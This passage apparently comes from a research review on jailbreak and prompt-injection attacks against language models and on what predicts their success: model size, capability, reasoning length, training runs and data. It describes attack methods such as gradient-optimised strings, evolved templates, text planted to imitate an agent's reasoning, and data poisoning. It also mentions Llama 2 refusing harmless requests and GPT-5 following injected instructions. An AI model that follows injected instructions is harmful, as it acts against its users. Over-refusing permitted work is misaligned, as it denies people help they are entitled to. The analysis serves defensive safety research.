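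To get around this, Ma and colleagues also compared frameworks that ran exactly the same model. Claude 4 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o each appeared in six to eight frameworks. With the same model working on the same tasks, behaviour differed clearly between frameworks in 85% to 96% of the comparisons. This is much better evidence that the framework affects what agents do, but it is less direct evidence for the claim, drawn from the regression, that the framework affects which behaviours go with success. Frameworks also differ in instructions, tools and limits all at once, so the comparison can't identify which of these matters.

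### How many models does a test need?

With few models, a meta-regression can detect only very large effects. If s is the standard deviation of the property and τ is the spread that remains around the line, the smallest slope that a test will detect 80% of the time is roughly

2.8 × τ/(s√k)

Suppose τ is 1 and the models' sizes have a standard deviation of 0.8 on the log10 scale, so that a typical model is about six times larger or smaller than the middle one. With 12 models, the smallest detectable slope is then about 1.0 in log-odds per tenfold increase in size, and with 50 models it is about 0.5. The figure for 12 models rises to about 1.2 after allowing for the poor estimate of τ that so few models give. Sampling noise would raise all these figures further.

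A test on 12 models would detect a slope of 0.5 only about a quarter of the time, even though a slope that size lowers a success rate from 50% to 38% when model size increases tenfold. With 12 models, an estimated slope has to reach about 0.84 to be statistically significant, so any team that found the effect would overstate it by around two-thirds or more. Sending each model more requests would not help, because the limit comes from the number of models.

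Pal's ten models gave a clear slope because they cover an unusually wide range of sizes and most of them lie close to the line. If a test on a dozen similar models finds no effect of size, that is only weak evidence that size has no effect. The Cochrane chapter by Deeks and colleagues warns reviewers not to conclude from a null result that no relationship exists, because many meta-regressions have too little power to find one.

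The chapter also recommends at least ten studies for each property in the regression, and more when the property is unevenly distributed, as it would be if 18 of 20 models came from one developer. Geissbühler, Hincapié and colleagues (2021) note in *Most published meta-regression analyses based on aggregate data suffer from methodological pitfalls* that ordinary regression may need fewer, but that nobody has established whether this holds for meta-regression. Most of the attack tests described so far covered between 3 and 19 models, so by the rule of ten each could examine at most one property.

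Analysts can easily test several properties, since developers publish a model's size, release date, context length and licence, among others. Testing ten properties that have no link to attack success, each at the usual 5% level, gives a 40% chance of at least one false positive if the tests are independent. Choosing one property before seeing the results avoids this. Harbord and Higgins provide a permutation test, which randomly reassigns the properties to the studies (here, the models) many times and counts how often the link is at least as strong as the real one. The test can also correct for the number of properties tried. But four models allow only 24 possible assignments, so even a perfect trend can't have a p-value below 4%.

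### Properties that move together

In Pal's test, model size is hard to separate from how the models were run. Pal ran the six models below 8 billion parameters locally, with their weights compressed to four bits, and reached the larger ones through a commercial gateway. Size explains 75% of the variance, but if x_i records only whether a model was local or hosted, it still explains 57%. The two shares add up to 132% because they largely overlap.

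A regression that includes both size and hosting doesn't show which one explains the spread. The slope for size hardly changes, at −1.02, but its interval widens and now runs from −2.11 to 0.07. The interval for the effect of hosting runs from about −2.0 to 2.2, so hosting could make models much safer or much less safe, or have little effect. The intervals are this wide because 81% of the variance in log size lies between the local and hosted groups, which leaves only the 19% within the groups to separate the two explanations.

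Pal acknowledges the problem and gives two more possible explanations. The larger models tended to have newer or better safety training, and the models were run with different text-generation settings. Running one model both locally and through the gateway would be the decisive check, but Pal did not do this.

Release date is also hard to separate from other model properties. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 jailbreaks on four Llama and eight GPT models and found that newer models were less vulnerable, most clearly within a family. The paper attributes this to advances in safety training, which is plausible, but newer models usually also have different pretraining data and greater general ability. Their developers may also have trained them on jailbreaks that were already public. A regression on release date would combine the effects of all these differences.

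The Cochrane chapter gives a medical example of the same mistake. Suppose bone marrow transplants for leukaemia work better when the sibling who donates is younger. Younger donors tend to have younger siblings, so the patient's age is probably what matters, and the donor's age may have no effect. Similarly, differences in attack success between language models could seem to depend on who developed them when they actually depend on the training methods each developer uses.

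In *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, Hardy (2026) combined 890 results on how well language models mark schoolchildren's short answers. The regression included random effects for the questions, the models and the researchers' methods, so that repeated tests of the same model were not treated as independent evidence. Agreement with human markers was on average 0.37 lower for decoder-only models, which predict text one piece at a time, than for encoders, which read the whole answer at once. Hardy leaves open whether the training objective or poor implementation by researchers caused the gap, because the random effects account for repetition but not for every difference in how people use the two kinds of model.

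Some model properties correlate with an attack's effect only because of how the effect is calculated. For example, an analyst might ask whether an attack adds more to the success rate of models that already comply with plain requests. The attack's effect is the success rate with the attack minus the rate without it, so any noise that raises the plain rate also lowers the measured effect. Geissbühler and colleagues note that this can create a correlation as strong as −0.71 between two unrelated quantities. Specialized methods correct for this, but analysts rarely use them.

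### Models from the same family

A regression overstates the evidence from related models more for some properties than for others. Suppose a test covers 12 models in three families of four, and results within a family correlate at 0.6. For a property that every member of a family shares, such as the developer, the 12 models provide only about as much evidence as four independent ones. The overstatement is smaller for a property that varies within families, such as size, because models in the same family make good comparisons for each other.

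Developers don't always disclose a model's ancestry, but researchers can partly reconstruct it. *PhyloLM* (2024) adapts a method from genetics to build family trees of models, treating a piece of text as a gene and each model's continuation of it as a variant of that gene. The trees recovered known families, and distance on the tree helped predict scores on ordinary benchmarks. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares PhyloLM's distances with a second measure of how differently two models generate text. Across 30 models, the second measure helped predict which pairs failed together, even after accounting for PhyloLM's distance.

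Linguists have the same problem, since related languages inherit features from a common ancestor. *Computational Typology* (2025) examines whether the position of a language's affixes is correlated with whether it puts words like "in" and "on" before or after the noun. Its model separates each feature into a part shared by the language family and a part specific to the language. The two features were correlated across families, but the data couldn't show whether they were also correlated within a family.

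A trend across families can run opposite to the trend within each one. Suppose attacks on family A succeed 50% of the time against a model with 1 billion parameters and 60% against one with 10 billion. Family B has better safety training, and the rates are 20% for a model with 10 billion parameters and 30% for one with 100 billion. A regression on all four models gives a slope of −0.42 per tenfold increase in size, as if larger models were safer. But within each family the larger model is easier to attack, with slopes of 0.41 and 0.54. Giving each family its own β0 would reveal the upward slope.

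The general form of this mistake is common in medicine. In a random sample of published reviews, Geissbühler and colleagues found 81 that used meta-regression on trial-level data. Of these, 53 risked making it because they used averages, such as the mean age of a trial's patients, to draw conclusions about individuals. Geissbühler and colleagues looked for three problems in all, and 57 reviews had at least one. Only two of those 57 openly discussed the limitations.

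### Which designs give better evidence?

A regression over public models is the weakest design for finding causes, but it takes the fewest resources and can cover the most models, including commercial ones that outsiders can't retrain. It is useful for finding properties worth testing more closely.

Comparing models within one family is better because the developer and much of the training method are usually the same. The Cochrane chapter similarly considers differences within a study more reliable than differences between studies, especially if several studies show the same pattern. But models within a family can still differ in other ways. Pal's Llama family combines two generations, and in both the Llama and Qwen families the largest model was hosted while the smaller ones ran locally. Only the steps from 1 to 3 billion parameters in Llama and from 0.5 to 7 billion in Qwen2.5 keep both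 the family and the way of running the model the same. The success rate fell in both, but two small steps are weak evidence about size in general.

Matched pairs provide a stronger test still. The two members of a pair should be as alike as possible apart from one property, for example a model before and after safety training, or the same weights with and without compression. Comparing them removes the effect of whatever they share, which also makes the estimate more precise. Suppose τ is 1 and the log-odds of the two members correlate at 0.8. With 80% power, the smallest difference in log-odds that a study of 12 pairs could detect is about 0.6, compared with about 1.2 for a study of 24 unrelated models, 12 of each kind. However, published pairs often differ in several ways, as the frameworks in Ma and colleagues' matched comparisons did.

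The best evidence comes from training new models that differ in one chosen factor. The researcher decides which model gets which training data or safety method, so the factor can't be a stand-in for the developer, the release date or anything else. Each setting needs several training runs to separate the factor's effect from chance differences between runs with the same recipe. Researchers have built grids of pretraining runs for this purpose, but the expense limits the size of the models. An effect found in small models may weaken or disappear in the largest ones, where a regression over public models is often the only check available to outsiders.

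## Do larger and more capable models resist attacks better?

Larger and more capable models could plausibly resist attacks better or worse. A larger model usually recognises a harmful request in more disguises, and it may learn more from the same safety training. But it also follows complicated instructions better, and many jailbreaks are complicated instructions. A very small model may not understand a disguised request at all, and most tests count its confused reply as a failed attack.

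Capability here means a model's scores on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. It tends to rise with size within a model family. But a new small model can outscore an old large one, and developers often keep the size of their leading commercial models secret.

### Early studies of size

Ganguli and colleagues reported in 2022 that larger models were generally harder for people to attack, but they compared only three sizes. *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark with 18 attacks and 33 models, found no such trend. Its researchers used four of the attacks on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters in six families, and found that success rates were similar across sizes within a family but differed greatly between families. They concluded that training data and methods matter far more than size.

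The judge in *HarmBench* counts a response as a success if the model clearly tries to do what the attacker asked, even if it does so badly. This keeps a model's skill from being mistaken for willingness. For requests for copyrighted text, however, the judge counts a success only if the actual text appears. The success rate on these requests rose in the largest models, and the researchers suspect that smaller models couldn't reproduce the text.

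In *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) also found little or no benefit from size in models without explicit defences. The more detailed 2025 version of their study, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, covers ten Pythia models, which have 14 million to 12 billion parameters and were all trained on the same public data, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

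To compare tiny models fairly with large ones, Howe and colleagues turned most of the models into classifiers, which do tasks such as labeling an email as spam or a film review as positive. The attacks added a short string to the text. One chose the string at random, one searched for it using the model's gradients (which show how each change would affect the output), and one built it piece by piece. An attack succeeded if it changed a correct label to a wrong one. Even the smallest models did well on most of these tasks, and the researchers excluded any example that a model got wrong before the attack, so a lack of skill couldn't be mistaken for resistance.

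The effect of size depended on the task. On film reviews, the gradient-based attack succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. On a task that compared the lengths of two words, size made no difference. Results for the Qwen2.5 classifiers were similarly mixed.

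When Howe and colleagues tested instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models on harmful requests, the larger models did resist attacks better. Unlike the classifiers, these models had gone through safety training, and Howe and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from it. That is plausible, but this part of the study covered only one model family, whose developer hasn't published all the details of its training.

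### Do larger models gain more from a defence?

Howe and colleagues tested this idea with adversarial training, in which a developer attacks a model and then trains it to respond correctly to the attacks. In each round, they added 200 newly attacked examples to a pool and trained the classifier on a mixture of attacked and ordinary text. After five rounds, the attack success rate on several tasks fell from above 90% to below 20%.

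Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of resistance, but more computation overall, because each round uses more. A large model that started with an advantage kept it but didn't widen it.

The larger models' protection did carry over better to a changed attack. The training used attack strings at the end of the text. When Howe and colleagues moved the string to 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their resistance and small ones lost more of it. With the string at the beginning, no model kept much resistance.

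They also compared the costs of attack and defence. Let D be the computation that a defender spends on adversarial training, and A the computation that an attacker then needs to succeed 2% of the time, both as a share of the cost of pretraining the model. For each model size, the results roughly follow

A = cD^b

where c and b are constants, and b was below 1 for every size. If b were 0.5, for example, doubling the defender's spending would raise the attacker's costs by only 41%, so an attacker who also doubled their spending would gain ground. But c was higher for larger models. If that continues, attacking a sufficiently large model could eventually cost more than defending it.

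This forecast extrapolates a long way from Pythia models that classify spam and face one kind of attack. It also compares the compute a defender uses once, for training, with A, the compute used to attack a single example.

### Small models that don't understand the attack

*Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of small models, shows how the effect of size can change with the attack. It tested 59 instruction-tuned models with 135 million to 5 billion parameters, using 70 harmful questions and 12 methods, including asking the question plainly.

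Model size had almost no correlation with the average success rate of attacks on a model (+0.11, where −1 would mean that larger models always resist attacks better). But larger models tended to be more vulnerable to two attacks that disguise the request in a long, elaborate prompt. The correlation was +0.44 for an attack that evolves templates written by people, and +0.50 for one that combines a template with an optimised string.

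The same pattern appears within series of closely related models. In ten of 12 series from their results, the largest model was more vulnerable than the smallest to evolved templates. The count was also ten for the template with a string. For plain requests, the largest model was more vulnerable in five series, less vulnerable in five and equally vulnerable in two. So within this range of sizes, being larger didn't reliably help even with plain requests.

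A benefit for plain requests does appear in the two larger models that Wang and colleagues added for comparison.

| Model | Plain request | Evolved template | Template with string | Average of 12 methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StableLM-2, 1.6B | 75.7% | 65.7% | 80.0% | 68.0% |
| StableLM-2, 12B | 18.6% | 85.7% | 94.3% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 41.4% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3, 14B | 20.0% | 10.0% | 95.7% | 40.6% |

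The 12-billion-parameter StableLM model refuses most of the plain requests that the smaller one answers, but it is more vulnerable to both disguised attacks. The larger Qwen3 model resists one of the disguised attacks better than the smaller one does, but the other almost always succeeds against it. The averages suggest a modest benefit from size in both families, but they hide these reversals.

Wang and colleagues attribute the reversals to the larger models' greater ability to follow instructions. To check, they used another model to score how relevant each response was to the attacker's goal. The families that seemed to resist complex attacks best had the lowest scores, and their scores fell the most when the request was disguised. One family had a success rate below 10% against an attack that builds up over several turns, apparently because the models lost track of the conversation. An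 attacker gets nothing useful from such a model, but its safety training is not the reason, and a more capable successor may lose this protection.

The type of attack mattered differently in *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026), which tested three Qwen2.5 models on 200 harmful requests, with up to ten attempts at each. From the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) to the largest (7 billion), the success rate of a gradient-based attack fell from 99% to 73%, while that of a set of fixed templates fell only from 99% to 94%. Because the templates' success rates were so close to 100%, fewer attempts per request might have shown a clearer difference between the models.

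Ehghaghi and colleagues also found that the gradient-based attack needed 20 times as much computation to reach a 50% success rate on the largest model as on the smallest. Most of that increase comes from running a larger model. The largest model is 14 times the size of the smallest, so each query takes about 14 times as much computation, whether or not the model is more resistant.

A greater ability to learn can also make a model more vulnerable during training. In data poisoning, an attacker slips harmful examples into the training data. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen et al., 2024) found that larger models were more susceptible and learned harmful behaviour from less exposure to it. This result can't be compared directly with a jailbreak success rate, because poisoning requires access to the training data. But it shows that larger models can be more vulnerable for reasons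 other than following instructions better.

### The gap between attacker and target

A target's capability may matter mainly in relation to the attacker's. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested this with more than 600 pairs of models, in which one model wrote jailbreaks against the other. The 29 targets ranged from small open models to leading commercial ones. The researchers removed the attackers' safety training so that these models wouldn't refuse. In each pair, the attacker tried to get the target to comply with 50 harmful requests, using four attack methods and up to 25 attempts. The analysis used the most successful method.

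They measured capability by the share of correct answers on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects. The capability gap is the log-odds of the attacker's score minus the log-odds of the target's. For a typical target, they found

log-odds of success = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

If the attacker and target have the same score, the gap is zero and the formula predicts a 31% success rate. It predicts about 8% for an attacker that scores 60% against a target that scores 80%, and 71% if the scores are reversed. A test with a fixed attacker will therefore tend to show lower success rates as its targets improve, even if a stronger attacker could still break them.

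The formula combines the attacker's effect and the target's effect, and the evidence for the attacker's effect is better. Panfilov and colleagues could estimate it by running many attackers against the same target, which holds the target's safety training constant. Estimating the target's effect required comparing different targets. More capable models are often newer and may have had better safety training, which could account for some of the difference between targets.

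Four early Llama models, all three sizes of Llama 2 and the smaller Llama 3, resisted attacks far better than their MMLU-Pro scores would predict. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that the models' safety training is the reason, since Llama 2 was known for refusing even harmless requests. When the researchers leave out these four, capability explains 83% of the variance in how vulnerable the targets were to their strongest attacker. Using that figure for all 29 models would overstate how much capability matters, because the four outliers are evidence that something else matters a great deal.

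In a useful test of the curve, Panfilov and colleagues fitted it to Qwen2.5 models and then predicted the success rates for leading commercial reasoning models. The predictions were close to the measured rates. They also forecast that human attackers will become less effective as models become more capable than they are. That forecast assumes a person's skill at jailbreaking corresponds to a score of 89.8% on MMLU-Pro, and that new attack methods won't change the curve. Both assumptions are doubtful, since people can learn a new trick from one success and use it on many requests.

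### A recent comparison of twelve models

In Pal's test, attack success rates fell steeply as model size increased within both the Qwen2.5 and Llama families, which conflicts with *HarmBench*. But the way Pal ran the models also varied with size, so the test is weak evidence about the effect of size itself.

Pal also sent each model the same requests without the jailbreak prompts. Adding a jailbreak prompt raised the log-odds of success by between 1.7 and 2.9 for all 12 models. In percentage points, the success rate rose by 59 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and by 8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This gap makes small models look far more sensitive to jailbreaks, but it is large mainly because they started from higher rates.

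The six small models still had a slightly larger average shift than the six large ones, by 0.33. That gap could easily come from errors by the judge. If the judge caught 90% of successes and wrongly counted 1% of failures as successes, correcting for this would shrink the gap to 0.03. Pal assumed these error rates for illustration and didn't measure them.

If jailbreak prompts shift every model by about the same amount, size should matter about equally with and without them. When fitted to the plain requests, the earlier regression gives a fall of 0.79 in log-odds for each tenfold increase in size, close to the fall of 0.98 with jailbreaks. So Pal's prompts didn't reverse the effect of size, whereas the disguised attacks did in some of the model families that Wang and colleagues tested.

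Mixtral and Phi-3.5-mini fit the trend worst, and Pal offers possible explanations for both. Mixtral was more vulnerable than its size predicts. It uses only about 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters at a time, so its total size may be the wrong measure. But DeepSeek-V3 also uses only some of its parameters at a time, and it was one of the most resistant models. Mixtral is also the oldest model tested, so Pal considers weaker safety training just as likely an explanation.

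Phi-3.5-mini resisted attacks better than its size would suggest. Attacks on it succeeded less than half as often as attacks on the slightly smaller Llama-3.2-3B. Pal warns that this gap depends on how the judge treats incoherent replies, but subtracting every incoherent reply from the successes still leaves Phi's rate at 16.2% and Llama's at 36.4%. The models' different text-generation settings are a more serious concern, because Phi always chose the most likely next word while Llama chose with some randomness.

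### Agents and public competitions

A prompt injection against an agent succeeds only if the model can carry out the attacker's task. In an extreme example from *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026), attacks on a Qwen3 agent with 0.6 billion parameters succeeded 0.1% of the time. That low rate doesn't show that the agent is safe, because it could complete only 10.2% of its ordinary tasks.

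Among more capable agents, capability is only weakly linked to resistance to attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition in which almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to attack agents built on 22 leading models. More capable models tended to be somewhat less vulnerable, but there were many exceptions. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities, but attacks succeeded against them at very different rates. GPT-4.5, which the paper describes as about ten times the size of GPT-4o, was not correspondingly harder to attack.

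In their later competition with 13 models, Dziemian and colleagues found a correlation of −0.31 between attack success and capability, measured by scores on a test of graduate-level science questions. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, so more capable models could be much more resistant to attacks or somewhat less resistant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% of the time against Kimi K2.

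Within Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, the more capable models did resist attacks better. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time on Opus (the most capable), 1.0% on Sonnet and 1.3% on Haiku. Three models from one developer are weak evidence of a general rule, particularly because only Haiku ran with reasoning switched on.

In *INFUSE*, which benchmarks agents that work through a command line, Nguyen and colleagues found a similar correlation of −0.28 between attack success and MMLU-Pro scores across 16 models. The true correlation may be even weaker, because the 16 include Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose result is unreliable, as described earlier.

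*INFUSE* found that the larger model was less vulnerable than the smaller one in the Llama and Gemma families. But attack success rose from 20.9% to 25.7% between the Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, and from 8.4% on GPT-5-Nano to 26.3% on the much larger GPT-5. Records of the runs suggest that GPT-5 often mistook the injected instructions for a legitimate part of the job. GPT-5 was also highly capable, completing the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs.

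### Does more reasoning help?

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer can let them write more or less of it. This changes the amount of computation without changing the model's size, so a tester can compare the same model at different amounts of computation.

The benefit of longer reasoning seems to depend on the attack. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) tested several open models with reasoning allowances of 100 to 16,000 tokens (pieces of words). Longer reasoning generally improved resistance to prompt injection. It also helped against attempts to extract a model's confidential instructions, where one model's resistance rose from about 60% to 80%. It made little difference for plainly harmful requests.

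*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra computation while answering helps a model resist attacks if training has enabled it to apply its security rules to unfamiliar ones. A model that has learned no useful rule would gain little from the extra computation. Experiments with attacks on models that read images broadly supported this hypothesis, though most of the models were small.

The competitions provide only a few comparisons of the same model with different amounts of reasoning. In 2025, switching on reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more resistant, while longer reasoning hardly helped o3-mini. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks from their competition, 30% worked on Kimi K2 with reasoning and 35% without it. The true benefit may be larger, because some of the replayed attacks had been selected for beating the reasoning version. The organisers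 planned to test models with and without reasoning in later rounds. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds up to August 2026.

Reasoning also gives attackers a new place to interfere. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) describes an attack that inserts a harmful question and a short jailbreak directly into a model's reasoning. In each model family, the smallest model resisted best, often because the inserted text didn't distract it from the user's question. Most attackers can't edit a model's reasoning, but they can imitate it. Dziemian and colleagues identified 27 attack strategies, and the most successful, which worked 4.3% of the time, was to plant text that looked like the agent's own thoughts. Most of the agents in that competition ran without reasoning, so it isn't clear how well this strategy works on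 models that reason.

### Why the studies disagree

The type of attack explains many of the contradictions. Size can help a model recognise a plain harmful request, but it can also help the model follow a disguised one, so an average over attacks depends on the mix of attacks tested. Studies of the same type of attack can still disagree. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that a gradient-based attack worked less well on larger Qwen2.5 models. Pal cites a study of DeepSeek-distilled models in which such an attack succeeded about 33% of the time on the model with 1.5 billion parameters and 55% of the time on the one with 32 billion. Differences in training are a likely reason for the disagreement, but neither study isolates their effect.

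The studies' findings also differ partly because they tested different ranges of models. Confusion protects models with a few hundred million parameters but should matter much less above a few billion, so the positive correlations that Wang and colleagues found probably don't extend to the largest models. A narrow range can also hide a real trend. Panfilov and colleagues found a strong link with capability across models from 1 billion parameters up to leading commercial systems, while the competitions covered mostly leading models, whose capabilities differ less. The competitions also tested agents, many of them through prompt injection, so the range of models is probably only part of the reason their results differ.

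In Pal's Qwen2.5 family, the log-odds of attack success fell by 0.73 for each tenfold increase in size between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, and by 1.96 between 7 and 72 billion. The fall was steepest in the range where *HarmBench* found no effect. This counts against Pal's suggestion that the range of sizes also helps explain the conflict with *HarmBench*, which had few models below 7 billion parameters. The design of the test is a more likely explanation, because Pal switched from compressed models on a local machine to hosted ones at the step from 7 billion parameters to larger models.

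Study design can change the measured effect of model size, even when two studies test the same models with similar attacks. Pal tried published jailbreak templates on Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, and so did Wang and colleagues. The success rate fell with size in Pal's test, from 65.6% to 53.8%, but rose in the test by Wang and colleagues, from 7.4% to 16.9%. Phi-3.5-mini had similar rates in both, 25.4% and 28.0%, which made it the safest of the three models in Pal's test and the most vulnerable in the other. The studies used different requests, selections of templates, text-generation settings and judges. Scoring both sets of responses with the same judge would be an easy way to find out how much of the conflict comes from the judging.

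## How much do pretraining data and the individual training run matter?

*HarmBench* attributes the large differences between model families to training data and methods. Each model also comes from one particular training run. Pretraining starts from random weights and presents the data in a random order, so a second run on the same data produces a different model. Developers rarely pay for a second run, and outsiders almost never see one.

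Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared repeated training runs directly in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They found that the individual run affects which jailbreaks work on a model far more than the pretraining data does. The data may matter more than the run for how often jailbreaks work overall, but the evidence for this is much weaker.

### 150 models from 25 data recipes

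A data recipe is a source of text together with the rules for filtering and mixing it. DataDecide, a public collection of models, covers 25 recipes, with three runs of each at 1 billion parameters. The three runs differ only in their seed, a number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. Chang and colleagues gave each of the 75 base models the same instruction tuning and safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models.

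The researchers sampled 20 responses from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and used an automated judge, WildGuard, to label each response as a refusal or not. A prompt's success rate on a model is the share of responses that were not refusals. A model's 3,212 rates form a profile of its weaknesses, and the researchers correlated the profiles of every pair of models.

Sampling noise lowers such correlations. If the true rate for a prompt is 50%, a rate measured from 20 responses will typically be off by 11 percentage points, so even two identical models would not correlate perfectly. Charles Spearman published a correction for this in 1904:

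corrected correlation = r / √(ρ_a × ρ_b)

Here r is the measured correlation, and ρ_a and ρ_b are the reliabilities of the two profiles. To find a profile's reliability, Chang and colleagues split the model's responses into two halves and correlated the profiles from each half. Each half has only ten responses per prompt, so they adjusted this correlation, h, upward to 2h/(1 + h), the value expected with 20 responses per prompt. A correlation of 0.90 between the halves gives a reliability of 0.95.

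In an early set of 12 models from one recipe, the average reliability was 0.945. Dividing a measured correlation by this reliability corrects it for noise. The correction raises the correlation between models built on the same run from 0.930 to 0.984, and between models from different runs from 0.767 to 0.81. Noise therefore explains most of the disagreement between models from the same run, but little of the disagreement between models from different runs.

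### Which jailbreaks work on a model?

The full set of 150 models gave nearly the same figures. A prompt counts as reliable in the table if it works on a model at least nine times in ten.

| What the two models share | Correlation of profiles | Reliable prompts that are also reliable on the other model | Template leads of 10–20 points that reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
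| Same data, different run | 0.811 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Different data and run | 0.779 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

Changing the run lowers the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowers it by only another 0.032. The first drop is 5.4 times the second (95% interval 4.0 to 7.2). The three kinds of pair ranked in the same order for all 25 recipes. Before the experiment, Chang and colleagues predicted that data would matter at least as much as the run.

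A correlation of 0.811 is still high, partly because some jailbreak templates work on nearly every model and some requests are hard for any model to refuse. For the 1,212 prompts that combine one of 91 templates with one of 300 requests, the researchers subtracted each model's average response to the template and to the request, leaving only the interaction between the two. These interactions correlated at 0.946 for models from the same run, 0.421 for models from different runs on the same data, and 0.365 for models with different data.

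The best template often changes between runs. The template with the highest success rate on one model was also the best on another model from the same run in 67% of pairs (interval 55% to 79%). When the other model came from a different run on the same data, this fell to 27% (19% to 35%). Some of these changes are near-ties, since each template's rate comes from only 5 to 24 prompts, so the last column of the table is more informative. If one template beats another by 10 to 20 points on one model, the order reverses about a quarter of the time on a new run. A ranking of attacks on one checkpoint may therefore apply only to that run.

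Strong jailbreaks mostly carry over between models even when their exact order changes, so an attacker loses less than these reversals suggest. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model and tried them on others. These prompts worked about 7% less often on a model from a different training run with the same data, and 8% less often on a model trained on different data.

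The profiles are also distinctive enough to identify which run a model came from. Using one model from each of the 75 runs as a reference, the researchers matched all 75 remaining models to the correct run. With just 50 random prompts, the matching was correct 98% of the time. Matching models from an unfamiliar run to their data recipe was much harder and succeeded for 24 of 50 models.

A judge that repeats the same mistake on two similar models could exaggerate their agreement. To check, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models without seeing the judge's verdicts. In their labels, the correlation was still higher between models from the same run than between models from different runs. The difference was 0.156 (interval 0.036 to 0.294), compared with 0.203 in the judge's verdicts on the same responses. The human labels support the main finding, but the interval is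 wide.

### Repeating a run from the same seed

Chang and colleagues tested whether the seed causes the differences between runs, in which case a developer could reproduce a model's weaknesses by reusing it. They repeated one run twice with the same data, starting weights and data order. Models from these same-seed runs correlated at 0.844 (interval 0.835 to 0.853). For the same recipe, models from different seeds correlated at 0.814 and models built on the same run at 0.985, so reusing the seed closed less than a fifth of the gap between those two figures.

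The runs diverged because graphics processors don't perform every calculation identically each time. For example, they may add the same numbers in a different order, which can change the rounding. Most of the weight tensors, the arrays that hold a model's weights, already differed slightly after the first training step. By the end of training, the first repeat's weights were 94% as far from the original's as the weights of a run with a different seed were.

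One further run shared only its starting weights with an existing run, and another shared only the data order. The correlation was 0.822 in both cases, and 0.823 when runs shared neither. The weaknesses seem to be specific to each run, rather than determined by any setting that a developer could record and reuse. But the intervals account only for uncertainty from the choice of prompts, and the experiment repeated only one run of one training recipe.

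About half of the disagreement between runs is tied to one number per prompt, at least for this recipe. That number is the model's position along a direction in its internal activations that indicates how strongly it leans toward refusing. For each prompt, Chang and colleagues set one model's position to match that of a model from another run, after adjusting for scale. Across 12 pairings, this closed about 49% of the gap between the correlation for different runs and the correlation for the same run. When they assigned the values to the wrong prompts, the two models agreed less than before the intervention.

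### How often do jailbreaks work?

A correlation doesn't measure the overall level of the success rates, which a comparison of averages depends on. If three jailbreaks work 10%, 20% and 30% of the time on one model and 40%, 50% and 60% of the time on another, the two sets of rates correlate perfectly, although the second model is much less safe.

Chang and colleagues split the variance in the 150 models' average success rates into parts due to the recipe, the run within the recipe, and the order of the post-training examples. The first row of the table gives the main result, and the other rows give results for a different judge or different prompts, with 95% intervals where the paper reports them.

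| Judge and prompts | Data recipe | Pretraining run | Post-training order |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, jailbreaks | 49% (12–70) | 32% (16–59) | 19% (11–37) |
| Qwen3Guard, jailbreaks | 23% (4–37) | 49% | 28% |
| Only where the two judges agree | 38% | 39% | 23% |
| WildGuard, harmless requests | 12% (0–30) | 72% (50–89) | 16% |

The recipe matters most on the main measure, but the intervals overlap heavily, and with the second judge the training run matters most. The researchers therefore don't rank the factors firmly for jailbreaks. The result is clearer for harmless requests, where how often a model answered depended mainly on its training run.

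These are shares of a small total variance. On WildGuard's scale, the standard deviation is 3.5 percentage points between recipes, 2.7 between runs and 2.1 between post-training orders, which combine to 4.9 points. In log-odds, the total variance is about 0.04, compared with about 1.2 for Pal's ten public models, which also differed in size, developer and post-training.

WildGuard, the judge, often marked refusals as successes, which accounts for some of this difference. Its average success rate for the 150 models was 52.8%. Chang and colleagues checked 400 responses by hand and lowered the figure to 27.8% (interval 23.0% to 32.4%) by multiplying each rate by the judge's precision. This also shrinks the differences between models, but correcting for false alarms should widen them. The hand labels imply that the judge caught about 98% of successes and wrongly marked about 37% of the other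 responses as successes. If those error rates were the same for every model, the true standard deviation would be about 8 points instead of 4.9, and the variance in log-odds would be nearly 0.2. That is still only about a sixth of the variance between Pal's models.

The 25 recipes are also probably more alike than the datasets of competing developers. Most are variants of a few large collections of web text, and none was designed to make a model safe. The most unusual recipe kept only the 3% of documents that a classifier rated most educational. Models trained on it had the highest attack success rate, 66.4% according to the judge, and their profiles correlated at only 0.647 with those of models trained on other recipes. Larger differences in data might therefore matter more than the averages suggest.

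### How many runs does a comparison need?

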